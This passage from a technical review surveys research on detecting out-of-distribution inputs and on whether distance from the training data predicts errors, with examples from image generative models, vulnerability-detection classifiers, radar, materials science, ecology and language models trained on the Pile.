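Balachandran found a similar problem in a detector that records how a transformer's embeddings change when some of its components are switched off. In four settings, the 10% of directions with the most variance contained 86–94% of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The 10% with the least variance contained at most 0.5% of the difference, but Mahalanobis distance gave them 9–27% of its weight. A common remedy, *shrinkage*, mixes the covariance matrix with one that has equal variance in every direction. Moving from full whitening towards ordinary distance raised AUROC in most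 settings, by up to 0.08, but lowered it in a few.

### High likelihood for the wrong images

A generative model can learn the density of raw images directly, which seems to avoid the need to choose features. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* with Glow, a model that computes an exact density, or *likelihood*, for any image. They trained Glow on CIFAR10's images of animals and vehicles, then gave it photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset.

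The model trained on CIFAR10 gave higher likelihoods to house numbers than to new CIFAR10 images. The averages were 2.39 bits per dimension for house numbers and 3.46 for the new CIFAR10 images, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image, which makes the density of a typical house number image about 2^3,300 times as high. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits, and two other kinds of generative model showed the same pattern. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR10 images.

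Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed an explanation based on the difference between density and probability. Probability is roughly density times volume, so a region with very high density can have almost no probability if its volume is small enough. For example, a standard Gaussian distribution in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the mean, but nearly all samples lie about 55 units away (the square root of 3,072) because there is so little volume near the mean. The density at the mean is about 10^667 times the density where the samples are. If the mean were a plain grey image, that image would have the highest likelihood, but the model would almost never generate it.

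They therefore suggested checking whether inputs have a *typical* likelihood instead of a high one. Their test averages the log-likelihood over a batch and flags the batch if that average is too low or too high compared with the training data. With Glow trained on CIFAR10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten, and wrongly flagged about 1% of CIFAR10 batches. It flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR100, whose images resemble those in CIFAR10, even when each batch contained 150 images. When Glow was trained on faces, CIFAR images had almost the same range of likelihoods as the faces, so no test based on average likelihood could reliably separate them.

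Typicality also has a theoretical weakness, because whether a point looks typical depends on which property the evaluator measures. Li and colleagues illustrate this with the same Gaussian. Its mean looks highly unusual when judged by distance from zero, but perfectly ordinary when judged by the average of its coordinates.

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, think the typicality explanation assumes that CIFAR10 and SVHN overlap. They reject that assumption and find it very plausible that no image could belong to both datasets. In their account, simple images such as house numbers lie near a surface with few dimensions. A model can put a very high density on that surface while giving it almost no probability, because the surface is so thin. They tested this by using the model to estimate the local dimension around each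 image, and accepting an image as familiar only if its likelihood and local dimension were both high.

For a model trained on CIFAR10, this raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.063 to 0.936, but for detecting faces only from 0.391 to 0.655. Kamkari and colleagues also tested two earlier remedies on the house numbers. Correcting for how well each image compresses gave 0.835, and comparing the likelihood with a second model's gave 0.299. When they reversed the datasets, training on house numbers and testing on CIFAR10, plain likelihood scored 0.987. The two remedies lowered this to 0.771 and 0.302, which suggests that researchers had fitted them to the cases where likelihood was known to fail.

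There is still a good argument for comparing two likelihoods. Zhang and Wischik's *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* defends the ratio as a principled method rather than just a patch. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input came from a new source depend on its density under that source divided by its density under the training distribution. Changing the units or coordinates also leaves the ratio the same, though it can change the densities. For example, numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 all have equal density, but their squares are densest near 0. However, using the ratio requires some idea of what the new source looks like. An evaluator can get this from a batch of deployment inputs, but it isn't available when monitoring for unknown dangers.

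*Resultant* (2024) calls this failure unresolved, and *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that generative models still detect unfamiliar inputs less well than dedicated discriminative models. But density estimates can be useful in an embedding space, and a later section describes one that covers billions of texts.

### The case against using classifiers to detect unfamiliar inputs

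Li and colleagues argue that classifiers are unsuited to detecting unfamiliar inputs. A large distance between embeddings means that an input has unusual features, and low confidence means that the model can't clearly assign the input to one of the classes it was trained on. Neither is the same as coming from a different distribution, and the paper claims that no adjustment to the scores can fully correct this mismatch.

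One study tested the features of several image classifiers by training a linear classifier, called an "oracle", to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The oracle was trained on labelled examples of both, which a real detector would not have, but it still could not fully separate ImageNet photographs from a difficult set of new classes. Its AUROC stayed below 0.95 even with the features of a very large model trained on internet-scale data.

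The detectors also performed worse than the oracle, largely because they gave weight to irrelevant features. When the team used the unfamiliar images to choose which directions to keep, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by an average of more than 10 percentage points. But the best directions for one unfamiliar dataset could make detection worse on another, so a developer could not choose them in advance.

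Confidence had different problems. Models often have low confidence on photographs of several objects, even when the photographs come from the training distribution. Confidence-based scores separated such photographs from new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Models often had high confidence on pictures of striped textures, although "striped" was not one of the classes. Across 14 models and three unfamiliar datasets, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted about two-thirds of unfamiliar ones.

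The paper considers several remedies and finds that each is limited. Training a model to be unsure about a collection of outliers improved detection on most of the datasets tested, but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on images of familiar classes that were photographed or processed differently. Adding an "other" class helped mainly with things that resembled its training examples. A network that learned this class from cups and skyscrapers could recognise bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice.

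Balachandran largely agrees with the critique. In 19 settings, a linear classifier trained with labelled unfamiliar inputs could identify them with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00. Detectors that used only familiar data generally did worse, because they can measure how far an input is from that data but can't learn which direction matters. The shortfall in AUROC was often modest, though, typically 0.02 to 0.10 for new classes similar to the known ones and close to zero for house numbers given to a CIFAR10 model.

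Some apparent failures also come from faulty tests. Balachandran first measured an AUROC of 0.326 for a detector on scanned documents, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The test used memos as the unfamiliar class, but the training data included memos, so the detector correctly classified them as familiar. After retraining without memos, Balachandran measured an AUROC of 0.911.

The critique matters less for predicting errors than for detecting new data. If a classifier has learned to ignore lighting, its embeddings may not reveal that the deployment images are darker, but this is harmless as long as its answers remain correct. In Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's tests, simple scores based on the model's output probabilities were best at finding misclassified images. New classes remain a serious problem, because the model may be confident about them. The argument about irrelevant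 features applies to detectors built without any unfamiliar data. An evaluator who already has a batch of deployment inputs can look for the directions in which they differ from the training data, using methods that a later section covers.

### Established practice in chemistry and environmental mapping

Researchers in some sciences ask where a model's tested accuracy should hold, rather than where an input came from. Chemists use models to predict properties such as toxicity from numerical descriptions of a molecule, and call the region where they trust a model its *applicability domain*. In 2004 the member countries of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, adopted five principles for validating such models for regulation, one of which is that a model should have a defined domain of applicability.

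The simplest domain is a box that covers the range of each descriptor in the training data. In the toy example, the box runs from 0 to 12 horizontally and from 0 to 2 vertically, so it includes the gap. Another common measure is *leverage*, which comes from linear regression:

h(x) = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

X is the table of training descriptors, with a column of ones for the intercept, and x is the new molecule's row. Modelers commonly distrust predictions with leverage above 3p/n, where p is the number of coefficients and n is the number of training molecules. Leverage equals 1/n + D²/(n − 1), where D is the Mahalanobis distance to a single mean, so leverage has the same weakness with clusters as that distance. In the toy example, leverage is lowest in the gap.

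Chemists can also compare molecules directly. A *fingerprint* lists which small structures a molecule contains, and the Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the number of structures they share divided by the number found in at least one of them. If two molecules contain 50 different structures between them and share 30, their similarity is 0.6. A prediction is inside the domain if the molecule is similar enough to its closest training molecules, but chemists often choose the cut-off by convention.

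Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, base the cut-off on how developers tested the model. They work on environmental maps, where a model may learn from measurements at a few hundred sites and then predict values for a whole continent. In cross-validation, developers divide the training data into parts called folds and test the model on each fold after training it on the others. The *area of applicability* is the area where the error found in cross-validation should apply.

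The area of applicability method first standardises every predictor, such as temperature or rainfall, and multiplies it by its importance in the model, so differences in unimportant predictors add little to the distance. The *dissimilarity index* of a new place is its distance to the nearest training example in this weighted space, divided by the average distance between pairs of training examples. To set a threshold, the method calculates the same index for each training example, using the nearest example from a different cross-validation fold. The threshold is the largest of these values after removing outliers. Places with an index above the threshold are outside the area of applicability.

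The choice of folds can change whether a point falls inside the area. In the toy example, without standardising or weighting, the average distance between training examples is 6.75, so the index of the gap is 4.12 / 6.75 = 0.61. If each fold is a single point, every example has a neighbour 2 away, the threshold is 0.30, and the gap is outside the area. If each square is a fold, the nearest example in the other fold is 8 or 10 away, the threshold is 1.48, and the gap is inside. The second result is reasonable because predicting one square from the other covers a greater distance than predicting the gap. The model's measured error would probably also be higher with the squares as folds.

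Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true value at every location. Inside the area of applicability, the prediction error was comparable to the cross-validation error. Outside it, the cross-validation error no longer applied. This was true for both randomly spread and clustered training sites, provided that the folds for clustered sites kept nearby sites together. One limitation is that the method uses only the distance to the nearest training example, so one isolated measurement can bring its surroundings inside the area.

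### When only the model is available

All of these methods use training data or a summary of it, but a model's weights may already contain part of that summary. Many image classifiers have *batch normalisation* layers, which store the mean and variance of each internal feature during training. A user who has only the weights can therefore calculate a rough Mahalanobis distance without any training data. Because these layers store only one mean per feature, the distance can be misleading for inputs that fall between clusters. *Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning* develops scores of this general kind, which it calls indicators, from a network's internal features and parameters.

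A post on the forum LessWrong, *how 2 tell if ur input is out of distribution given only model weights*, suggests changing the input slightly and measuring how much the output of an inner layer changes. Its author reasons that the kinds of input a network was trained on take up more of its internal space, while other kinds lie closer together, so a small change in the layer's output would suggest an unfamiliar input. The examples were photographs with and without scribbles drawn on them.

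The evidence for this method is thin. One commenter noted that the post showed only four images and that the differences between them did not look large. They added that a network's output could change quickly in some familiar regions and slowly in others. The method also does not measure the risk of error directly. In the neighbourhood argument, a fast-changing output makes larger errors possible, but under this method it would count as a sign that the input is familiar.

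A user with a language model's weights can also compute the likelihood of any text, to compare a new prompt with ordinary prompts. But the results on images are a reason not to assume that text with a high likelihood resembles the training data.

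## How well does distance predict errors in classifiers and scientific models?

If the neighbourhood argument holds in practice, a model should make more errors on inputs farther from its training data. Researchers have tested this on computer code, radar images, crystals and environmental maps. In most tests, errors became more common with distance, but the trend was often too weak to show which predictions were wrong.

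### Vulnerable code and its repairs

Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, tested models that look for security flaws in software. They used 8,065 pairs of C or C++ functions. One function in each pair has a known vulnerability, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, and the other is the same function after a programmer fixed it. The two often differ by only a few characters. Because every vulnerable function is paired with its fixed version, guessing gives 50% accuracy, and a model gains nothing by learning that some projects have more vulnerabilities than others.

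The test set has 845 pairs in five groups. Two of the groups, with 47% of the pairs, resemble the training data. The other three are unfamiliar in different ways:

- new patterns, where the type of weakness occurs in training but the kind of repair does not
- new projects, such as the PostgreSQL database, which the team kept out of training entirely
- later code, with vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024

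The main model was CodeBERT, a 125-million-parameter language model for code. The team fine-tuned it to label functions as vulnerable or patched, and to place functions with the same label close together in its embedding space. It labelled 61.4% of the test functions correctly. Qwen2.5-Coder, which has 7 billion parameters, reached 62.7%.

To measure how unfamiliar a function x is, the team whitened the embeddings and compared x with its k nearest training functions:

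distance(x) = 1 − average of cos(E(x), E(n)) over the k nearest training functions n

E is the whitened embedding. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Using a single neighbour (k = 1) best separated the three unfamiliar groups from the familiar ones, with an average AUROC of 0.739, compared with 0.598 for 100 neighbours. A simplified Mahalanobis distance reached only 0.547, probably because code forms many separate clusters.

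The best embeddings overall came from layer 3 of CodeBERT's 12 layers, before any fine-tuning. The last three layers scored between 0.704 and 0.717, and Ievtushenko and colleagues think training for the task removes information useful for measuring distance. Layer 3 was better than the last layers for recognising later code but slightly worse for recognising new patterns. A developer would need examples of unfamiliar code to choose the layer or the number of neighbours this way.

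### A steep trend and a weak ranking

The team sorted the 1,690 test functions by their distance in the fine-tuned CodeBERT and divided them into tenths. Accuracy was 83.4% in the nearest tenth and 47.9% in the farthest. But ranking individual functions by the same distance to predict errors gave an AUROC of only 0.593, where guessing would give 0.5.

The numbers of right and wrong answers at each distance show that these results are compatible. The paper gives accuracies for the nearest tenth, the nearest three tenths and the farthest four tenths, and the other figures follow from the overall accuracy.

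| Distance from training data | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest tenth | 141 | 28 | 83% |
| Second and third tenths | 222 | 116 | 66% |
| Fourth to sixth tenths | 314 | 193 | 62% |
| Farthest four tenths | 361 | 315 | 53% |

Accuracy is about 18 points lower in the second and third tenths of functions than in the nearest tenth, but only another 12 points lower in the farthest four tenths. Most functions, whether the model labels them correctly or not, are in the range where accuracy changes slowly. The table's four rows are enough to reproduce the AUROC of 0.593, counting ties as half. A steady decline from 83.4% to 47.9% would have given an AUROC of only about 0.65.

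This is partly because the task has only two labels. A model with no useful information about a function is still right half the time, and distance can't separate its correct guesses from its wrong ones. Suppose CodeBERT were always right on some functions and guessed at random on the rest. With an overall accuracy of 61.4%, it would be guessing on 77% of the test set. A score that identified those functions perfectly would still have an AUROC of only 0.69 for predicting errors.

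A trend across bins and a ranking of single inputs are therefore useful for different decisions. A security team could trust the model more on code near its training data, since accuracy on the nearest 30% of inputs was 71.6%. But if the team ignored the model on the farthest 40%, it would avoid 315 wrong answers and lose 361 right ones. The density bound of Ji and colleagues ranked errors much better on ordinary photographs, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.91, but the classifiers in that work did not have to separate pairs of nearly identical inputs with opposite labels.

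The trend was weaker when the team used CodeBERT's distances to predict the errors of Qwen2.5-Coder. Accuracy fell from 68.0% in the nearest tenth to 53.9% in the farthest, but the AUROC for individual errors was 0.556, so distance was a poor guide to any one answer. Qwen's average confidence fell only from about 81% to 78%, leaving it overconfident by about 13 points near CodeBERT's training data and about 24 points far from it. In this case, distance gave a reason to discount the model's confidence on unfamiliar code.

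### Near the wrong neighbours

Ranking the unfamiliar groups by average distance also gave the wrong order of difficulty. Later code was the farthest from the training data, with an average distance of 0.705, compared with about 0.65 for new projects and 0.49 for the familiar groups. But CodeBERT labelled 57.4% of later code correctly and only 51.7% of code from new projects.

The difference came from false alarms. The model labelled 50.7% of the patched functions in new projects as vulnerable, compared with about 40% in later code, a rate calculated from the published accuracies. The paper describes missed vulnerabilities as the main weakness on later code, where the model missed 45.5% of them, but the same calculation gives a miss rate of about 46% for new projects.

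The difference is clearer in the results for whole pairs. The model labelled both functions correctly in 39.5% of familiar pairs, 19.8% of pairs from later code and 18.9% of pairs from new projects. Because independent coin flips would get 25% of pairs right, Ievtushenko and colleagues conclude that the model systematically misjudges repairs. But a model can also score below 25% by giving both functions in a pair the same label, which makes exactly one label correct. Judging from the published percentages, this happened in about 75% of pairs from later code and 66% of pairs from new projects. Where the labels differed, both were correct in about 24 of 30 pairs from later code, but only 28 of 51 from new projects. The errors on later code therefore came mostly from giving both functions the same label, while on new projects the model distinguished between them more often but did little better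 than chance at identifying the safe one.

To find out why patched functions set off false alarms, the team compared each one's distance to the 10 nearest vulnerable training functions with its distance to the 10 nearest patched ones. The false-alarm rate was 9.4% in the tenth of functions that were closest to patched neighbours relative to vulnerable ones, and 58.8% in the tenth at the opposite extreme. New projects were the only group whose patched functions were, on average, closer to the centre of the vulnerable training functions than to the centre of the patched ones. The paper suggests that unfamiliar coding conventions push safe code into regions where the training examples are mostly vulnerable.

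A classifier's chance of error on an input depends on which training examples are nearby, as well as how near they are. The argument that a classifier should be accurate near its training data assumes that the nearby training example has the same correct answer as the input. Two patched functions can be equally far from the training data, so nearest-neighbour distance alone gives them the same score. But a vulnerability detector is more likely to raise a false alarm on the one whose neighbours are mostly vulnerable.

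The neighbours' labels predicted individual errors only weakly, though. The best of these proximity scores had an AUROC of 0.636. False alarms had an average of 5.1 vulnerable functions among their 10 nearest neighbours, compared with 4.6 for the patched functions that the model labelled correctly. Some association was likely from the start, because the team had trained this same network to group functions by label. The results also don't establish that the neighbours cause the false alarms.

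Accuracy also depended on the type of weakness. Out-of-bounds writes had an average distance of 0.546 and an accuracy of 72.2%. Use-after-free errors, in which a program uses memory it has already released, had a similar average distance of 0.566 but an accuracy of only 54.2%, despite 1,636 training examples. A model may need to track a piece of memory across a long stretch of code to recognise such an error. The team had shortened long functions to the changed lines and their surroundings, which may have removed the evidence.

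### One radar model, fifty training runs

Ievtushenko and colleagues used fixed training runs, so their results don't show how much the distances depend on chance. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained the same image classifier 50 times from different random starting points to recognise 10 types of target in simulated radar images with heavy random noise added. They counted an image as an outlier if its nearest-neighbour distance in the network's last hidden layer was above a threshold that about 1% of the reference images exceeded.

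Grey photographs of household objects and images of pure noise were outliers in every case. The radar images gave less consistent results. The table shows four of the runs, which the team chose to cover a range of accuracies.

| Run | Simulated, no noise: outliers / accuracy | Real, similar angle: outliers / accuracy | Real, high angle: outliers / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66% / 98% | 30% / 69% | 88% / 26% |
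| B | 92% / 91% | 30% / 80% | 89% / 68% |
| C | 48% / 99% | 16% / 81% | 82% / 45% |
| D | 91% / 93% | 32% / 87% | 96% / 81% |

In all four runs, the noise-free simulated images had more outliers and higher accuracy than the real images from a similar angle. Removing the noise makes an image unlike the training data but no harder to classify. About 60% of the noise-free images were the clean originals of training images, so high accuracy on them is unsurprising.

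On the high-angle images, run D had the most outliers and the highest accuracy. Runs A and B had nearly the same share of outliers, but their accuracies were 26% and 68%. Across all 50 runs, the share of outliers had a significant linear correlation with accuracy on only one of the four sets of radar images, the real images from a similar angle. That correlation was 0.36 in the expected direction, which accounts for about 13% of the variation in accuracy between runs. On the high-angle images, the correlation was 0.02, although that set had only 114 images, from two classes.

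Rainey and colleagues conclude that their outlier test can't replace measuring accuracy, but in their data it was somewhat useful for predicting which images a given model would get wrong. In each of the four runs, accuracy on the real images from a similar angle was between 10 and 24 percentage points lower for outliers than for other images. In run A, for example, it was 52% for outliers and 76% for the rest. The distances were much less useful for comparing runs, because each run learns its own embedding space and has its own threshold. Counting outliers is therefore a poor way to choose between two trained models.

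### New elements that are not far away

An evaluator may also assume that data is far from the training data because it belongs to a new category. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (*Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, 2024) examined this assumption using models that predict a material's formation energy, the energy absorbed or released when it forms from its elements. They built more than 700 tests from three databases, each time removing one group of materials from training and using it as the test set. A group might be every material containing magnesium or every crystal with a certain symmetry.

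Most of the tests were easy. They measured performance with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always giving the group's average, and negative for worse ones. A neural network called ALIGNN had an R² above 0.95 in 85% of the tests that left out one element from a database of 146,000 materials. A much simpler model made of decision trees did so in 68%. ALIGNN also exceeded 0.95 in every test that left out one space group, a detailed class of crystal symmetry. A slight distortion can move a crystal into a different space group, so removing one still leaves very similar crystals in the training data.

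To explain the exceptions, the team separated two meanings of "out-of-distribution" (OOD). A test set is *statistically* OOD if some attribute, such as the elements present, has a different distribution than in the training data. It is *representationally* OOD if it lies outside the region the training data covers in the model's representation space. All of the tests were statistically OOD, but many were not representationally OOD.

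The team checked this by reducing each material's representation to two dimensions and making a kernel density estimate of the training data. It counted a test material as inside the training domain if the density there was above a fixed threshold. When magnesium was left out of training, 76% of the magnesium materials were inside the domain. When oxygen was left out, 87% of the oxygen materials were outside, and R² was close to 0 for those but above 0.9 for the oxygen materials inside. Magnesium materials can fall inside the domain because representations that describe an element by properties such as its electronegativity let a model place magnesium near similar elements it has seen.

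Models trained on simpler materials can make accurate predictions for materials with five or more elements, a well-known result that other researchers had presented as an emergent ability of large models. Li, Rubungo and colleagues found that 92% of the more complex materials were inside the training domain. They call the predictions interpolation, meaning that the training data covers the region well, whether or not the new points fall within the data's convex hull.

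Density relates to error much as it does for code. Average error tended to fall as density rose, but some materials in dense regions had large errors and some in sparse regions had small ones. The two-dimensional maps add uncertainty because compressing a high-dimensional space can distort its densities. Density also doesn't indicate what kind of error to expect. ALIGNN's predictions for oxygen compounds were consistently too high but had a correlation of 0.9 with the true values, so they would still have been useful for ranking those compounds. A simple correction might have fixed much of the error.

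More training data reduced error only inside the domain. For materials with five or more elements, error fell steadily as the training set grew. For materials containing hydrogen, which were mostly outside the domain, error rose fivefold as the training set grew from 10,000 to 1 million materials without hydrogen. Over the same range, error on held-out materials from the training distribution kept falling, so a developer who checked only that error would have missed the problem.

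### Soil fungi and tree heights

Ecologists often have dense measurements in some regions and almost none in others, so they have reason to ask where a model will fail. In *Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features*, Young, Van Nuland and colleagues (2026) used satellite images and about 12,000 soil samples from Europe and Asia to predict how many species of a group of root-dwelling fungi live in the soil at a site. Their models explained just over half of the variation between samples when the researchers split the data at random, but about 30% when they kept the test sites about 2 kilometres from the training sites.

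The tenth of samples with the largest errors accounted for 39.7% of the total error. Many of them came from places such as the Siberian Arctic and isolated islands. The high-error samples had an average of 8 other samples within a kilometre, compared with 87 for the rest. They were also, on average, 0.83 standard deviations farther from the training data in embedding space.

Young and colleagues then measured how much of the total error they could have caught by flagging a tenth of the samples in advance. Random flagging would capture 10% of the error, and flagging the tenth with the largest errors would capture 39.7%. Flagging the samples farthest from the training data in embedding space captured 16.5%, and flagging those with the fewest other samples nearby captured 16.7%. Flagging the samples where the model predicted the most species did better, capturing 19.4%, because a model can be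 wrong by more species where more are present. The average error was 7 species in the quarter of samples with the lowest predictions and 72 in the quarter with the highest. For models that predict quantities, an evaluator should therefore check whether distance helps predict error beyond what the size of the prediction already does.

The usefulness of distance can also depend on which regions are in the training data. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) trained simple models to predict tree height from satellite embeddings. They compared each prediction's error with the distance to the five nearest training locations, weighted by importance as in the area of applicability method. The rank correlation between distance and error was 0.44 when they trained on Europe and tested on the other continents, but −0.04 when they swapped the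 training and test regions.

The likely reason is that Europe contained little that was new to a model trained on five continents. About 92% of the European test locations fell inside the area of applicability, so most of the remaining errors probably had causes other than unfamiliar inputs. The model trained only on Europe was less accurate and was applied to many landscapes unlike its training data. Benson and colleagues note that larger errors are also easier to rank.

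The team tried to improve the distance by rewriting each embedding as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any location. This ranked errors better than the original distance in 77 of 88 tests for tree height, but in only 41 of 88 for ground elevation. Random, untrained features helped with tree height about as much as trained ones, so the gain did not come from training the features to represent forests or fields. The team recommends using maps of the distance to choose places for closer checking, and testing the distance against known errors for each new quantity before relying on it.

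## Does the pattern hold for models trained on web-scale data?

A large language model learns from so much text that almost any question resembles something in it. Distance to the nearest training text might therefore vary too little to predict failures. Researchers can rarely measure that distance, because few developers publish their training data. Studies of models with public data have found a fairly clear pattern for individual facts and a much weaker one for passages of text and whole tasks.

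### Facts and how often they occur

Early evidence came from counting how often terms appear in training data. Razeghi and colleagues (2022) found that language models did better on arithmetic problems when the numbers were common in that data. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) similarly found that models did better on factual questions about frequently mentioned people and things. Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023), in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, give "24" and "Obama" as examples of frequent terms. A model that had learned a general method for arithmetic should do about equally well with rare numbers, so the arithmetic result suggests that these models relied partly on familiar examples.

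Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for a cause inside the model. They studied about two dozen kinds of fact, such as a country's capital, and counted how often the two names in each fact appeared together in training. For OLMo, a family of models with public training data, this meant searching about 2 trillion tokens. They tested whether one linear function could convert the model's internal representation of any country into that of its capital. They scored the function by how often editing the representation with it changed the model's answer as intended.

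In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, this score had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the names appeared together and 0.74 with the model's accuracy. The average score was above 0.9 for kinds of fact whose names appeared together at least 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J, another open model, and 4,000 for a smaller OLMo.

OLMo sometimes got rare facts right. It named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although the star and constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in its training data. Low counts therefore predict wrong answers less reliably than high counts predict right ones.

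### Adding test questions to the training data

Counting terms requires knowing which terms matter. *LMD3* (Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues, 2024) tested a more general idea, that a model answers a question more accurately when the training data contains more text similar to it.

The researchers first added paraphrased test questions to a model's training data themselves. They chose 1,000 of the 14,042 questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and had GPT-4 Turbo paraphrase each one three times. They mixed different numbers of paraphrases, with or without exact copies of the original questions, into about 100,000 practice questions, then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each mixture for two passes.

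The team measured density by embedding every question with a small separate model and computing a kernel density estimate, which is higher for questions with more training examples nearby. This requires neither the right answers nor any output from Llama 2. Density and accuracy on the leaked questions both rose as the team added paraphrases, and rose further with an exact copy. In the team's regression, an exact copy multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 1.9, which would raise a 50% chance to 65%. Density also predicted accuracy when the regression used it in place of the number of copies.

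Leaked questions were much easier to distinguish from the others when they had leaked as exact copies than as paraphrases, partly because the bumps are narrow. With a bandwidth of 0.1 and embeddings of length 1, an exact copy adds 1 to the sum, while a paraphrase with a cosine similarity of 0.9 adds only about 0.00005.

Leaked questions are an extreme case, because the model has already trained on the same problems. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing the practice questions for one broad subject area at a time. Density fell as expected, but accuracy changed little and inconsistently. For example, removing the mathematics questions seemed to affect accuracy on biology most. They call the experiment inconclusive. Llama 2 had probably learned much about every subject before fine-tuning, from data they did not change.

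### Density in 3.5 billion passages

The team then studied natural differences in density, using Pythia 6.9B and its training data, a public collection of text called the Pile. They cut its 134 million documents into about 3.5 billion overlapping passages of 50 words. An exact density estimate would require 3.5 billion distances for every query, so they split it into two parts:

density at x ≈ (k/n) × average bump height at x over the k nearest passages + ((n − k)/n) × average bump height at x over m random passages

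Here n is the number of passages, k is 1,000 and m is 10,000. The nearest passages are counted exactly, and the random ones represent all the others.

The outcome was *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. For 10,000 passages from the Pile itself, perplexity fell as the density of the nearest passages rose, but it rose slightly with density measured against the random passages.

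Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that this reversal comes from the geometry of high-dimensional space, where being close on average to random points means "being close to nothing in particular". In the earlier eight-point example, wide bumps similarly made the empty gap look denser than the centre of a square.

Combining the two parts does not solve the problem, because the random part dominates the sum. If the embeddings have length 1 and the bandwidth is 0.5, as the team set it here, an exact copy adds 1 to the sum and an unrelated passage at a right angle adds about 0.018. At that rate, 1,000 exact copies would add 1,000, while 3.5 billion unrelated passages would add about 64 million. The team therefore analysed the parts separately. A much narrower bandwidth would remove the unrelated passages from the sum, but then only near-copies would count.

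The results were weaker for text from outside the Pile. On MMLU, the perplexity of the questions was significantly related to the average distance to the nearest passages, but not to the density of those passages. The perplexity of the correct answers fell slightly as density rose. On OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers, density was related to the perplexity of the questions but not of the answers. The results for answers are the most relevant to forecasting errors, but this part of the study did not measure accuracy.

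Lower perplexity in dense regions may also partly reflect repetitive text. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, compared the predictions of Pythia models with counts from the Pile. For example, if a phrase occurs 100 times and the same token follows it 90 times, the count-based probability of that token is 0.9. A model that minimised its training loss would reproduce these probabilities.

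Izzo sampled phrases of many lengths and frequencies. The model matched the counts almost perfectly on 20% of them, with a total variation distance of at most 0.0056. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and runs from 0 to 1. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, the best-matched tenth of phrases occurred a median of about 22,000 times, and the worst-matched tenth occurred a median of two times. Many of the best matches were templates or standard pieces of code that nearly always continue the same way.

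Even among phrases with at least 10,000 occurrences, the match was worse when the next token varied more, with a rank correlation of 0.81. A poor match on a rare phrase is not necessarily an error, because a phrase that occurs once in the Pile has only one recorded continuation, and a good model should also give some probability to others. The method applies only to strings that occur in the training data, so it can't forecast performance on new prompts.

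### Familiar language, difficult tasks

Yauney and colleagues also used Pythia 6.9B and the Pile, but they measured accuracy. In one test, the model classified posts as coming from a forum about bicycles or one about theoretical computer science. It was most accurate in English, the main language of the Pile, and less accurate on translations. Accuracy also tended to fall gradually as the team translated more of each post. Similarity to the training data predicted accuracy within this one task, where only the language changed.

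Similarity to the training data did not predict accuracy across different tasks. The team compared six measures of similarity with scores on BIG-bench Lite, a varied set of language tasks, using three models and two ways of prompting. None of the 30 correlations was significant after correction for the number of tests. The strongest, −0.67, was between a model's score on a task and how much the task's word pairs differed from those in the training data. It was in the expected direction and would have been significant on its own. The measures also did not correlate significantly with each other, so the choice of measure could change which tasks looked most similar to the training data.

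The pattern was no clearer for individual questions. Within each task, the questions Pythia answered correctly were not consistently closer to any document in the Pile than those it got wrong. The result was similar for a fine-tuned T5 3B model on another benchmark, GLUE, for similarity to both its original training data and its fine-tuning data.

One reason is that a task can use familiar language and still be difficult. Yauney and colleagues showed this by giving the model forum posts again and asking whether the author had posted before or after noon. The posts were about as similar to the Pile as those in the first test, but the model did no better than guessing.

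The studies differ in ways that could explain their different conclusions.

| | Kirchenbauer and colleagues | Yauney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training text compared | 50-word passages | Longer documents |
| Main outcome for pretraining data | Perplexity | Accuracy |
| Comparison | Texts within one dataset | Whole tasks, and questions within a task |
| Changed the training data | Yes, for fine-tuning | No |

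The results are also compatible, because perplexity can change slightly without changing which answer the model ranks first. A density effect may therefore be real but too small to show up in accuracy. Yauney and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the similarity hypothesis. They note that their benchmarks may all have been too similar to the training data for the differences to matter, and that if a model fails at everything, its accuracy can't vary with similarity.

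### Changing the training data on purpose

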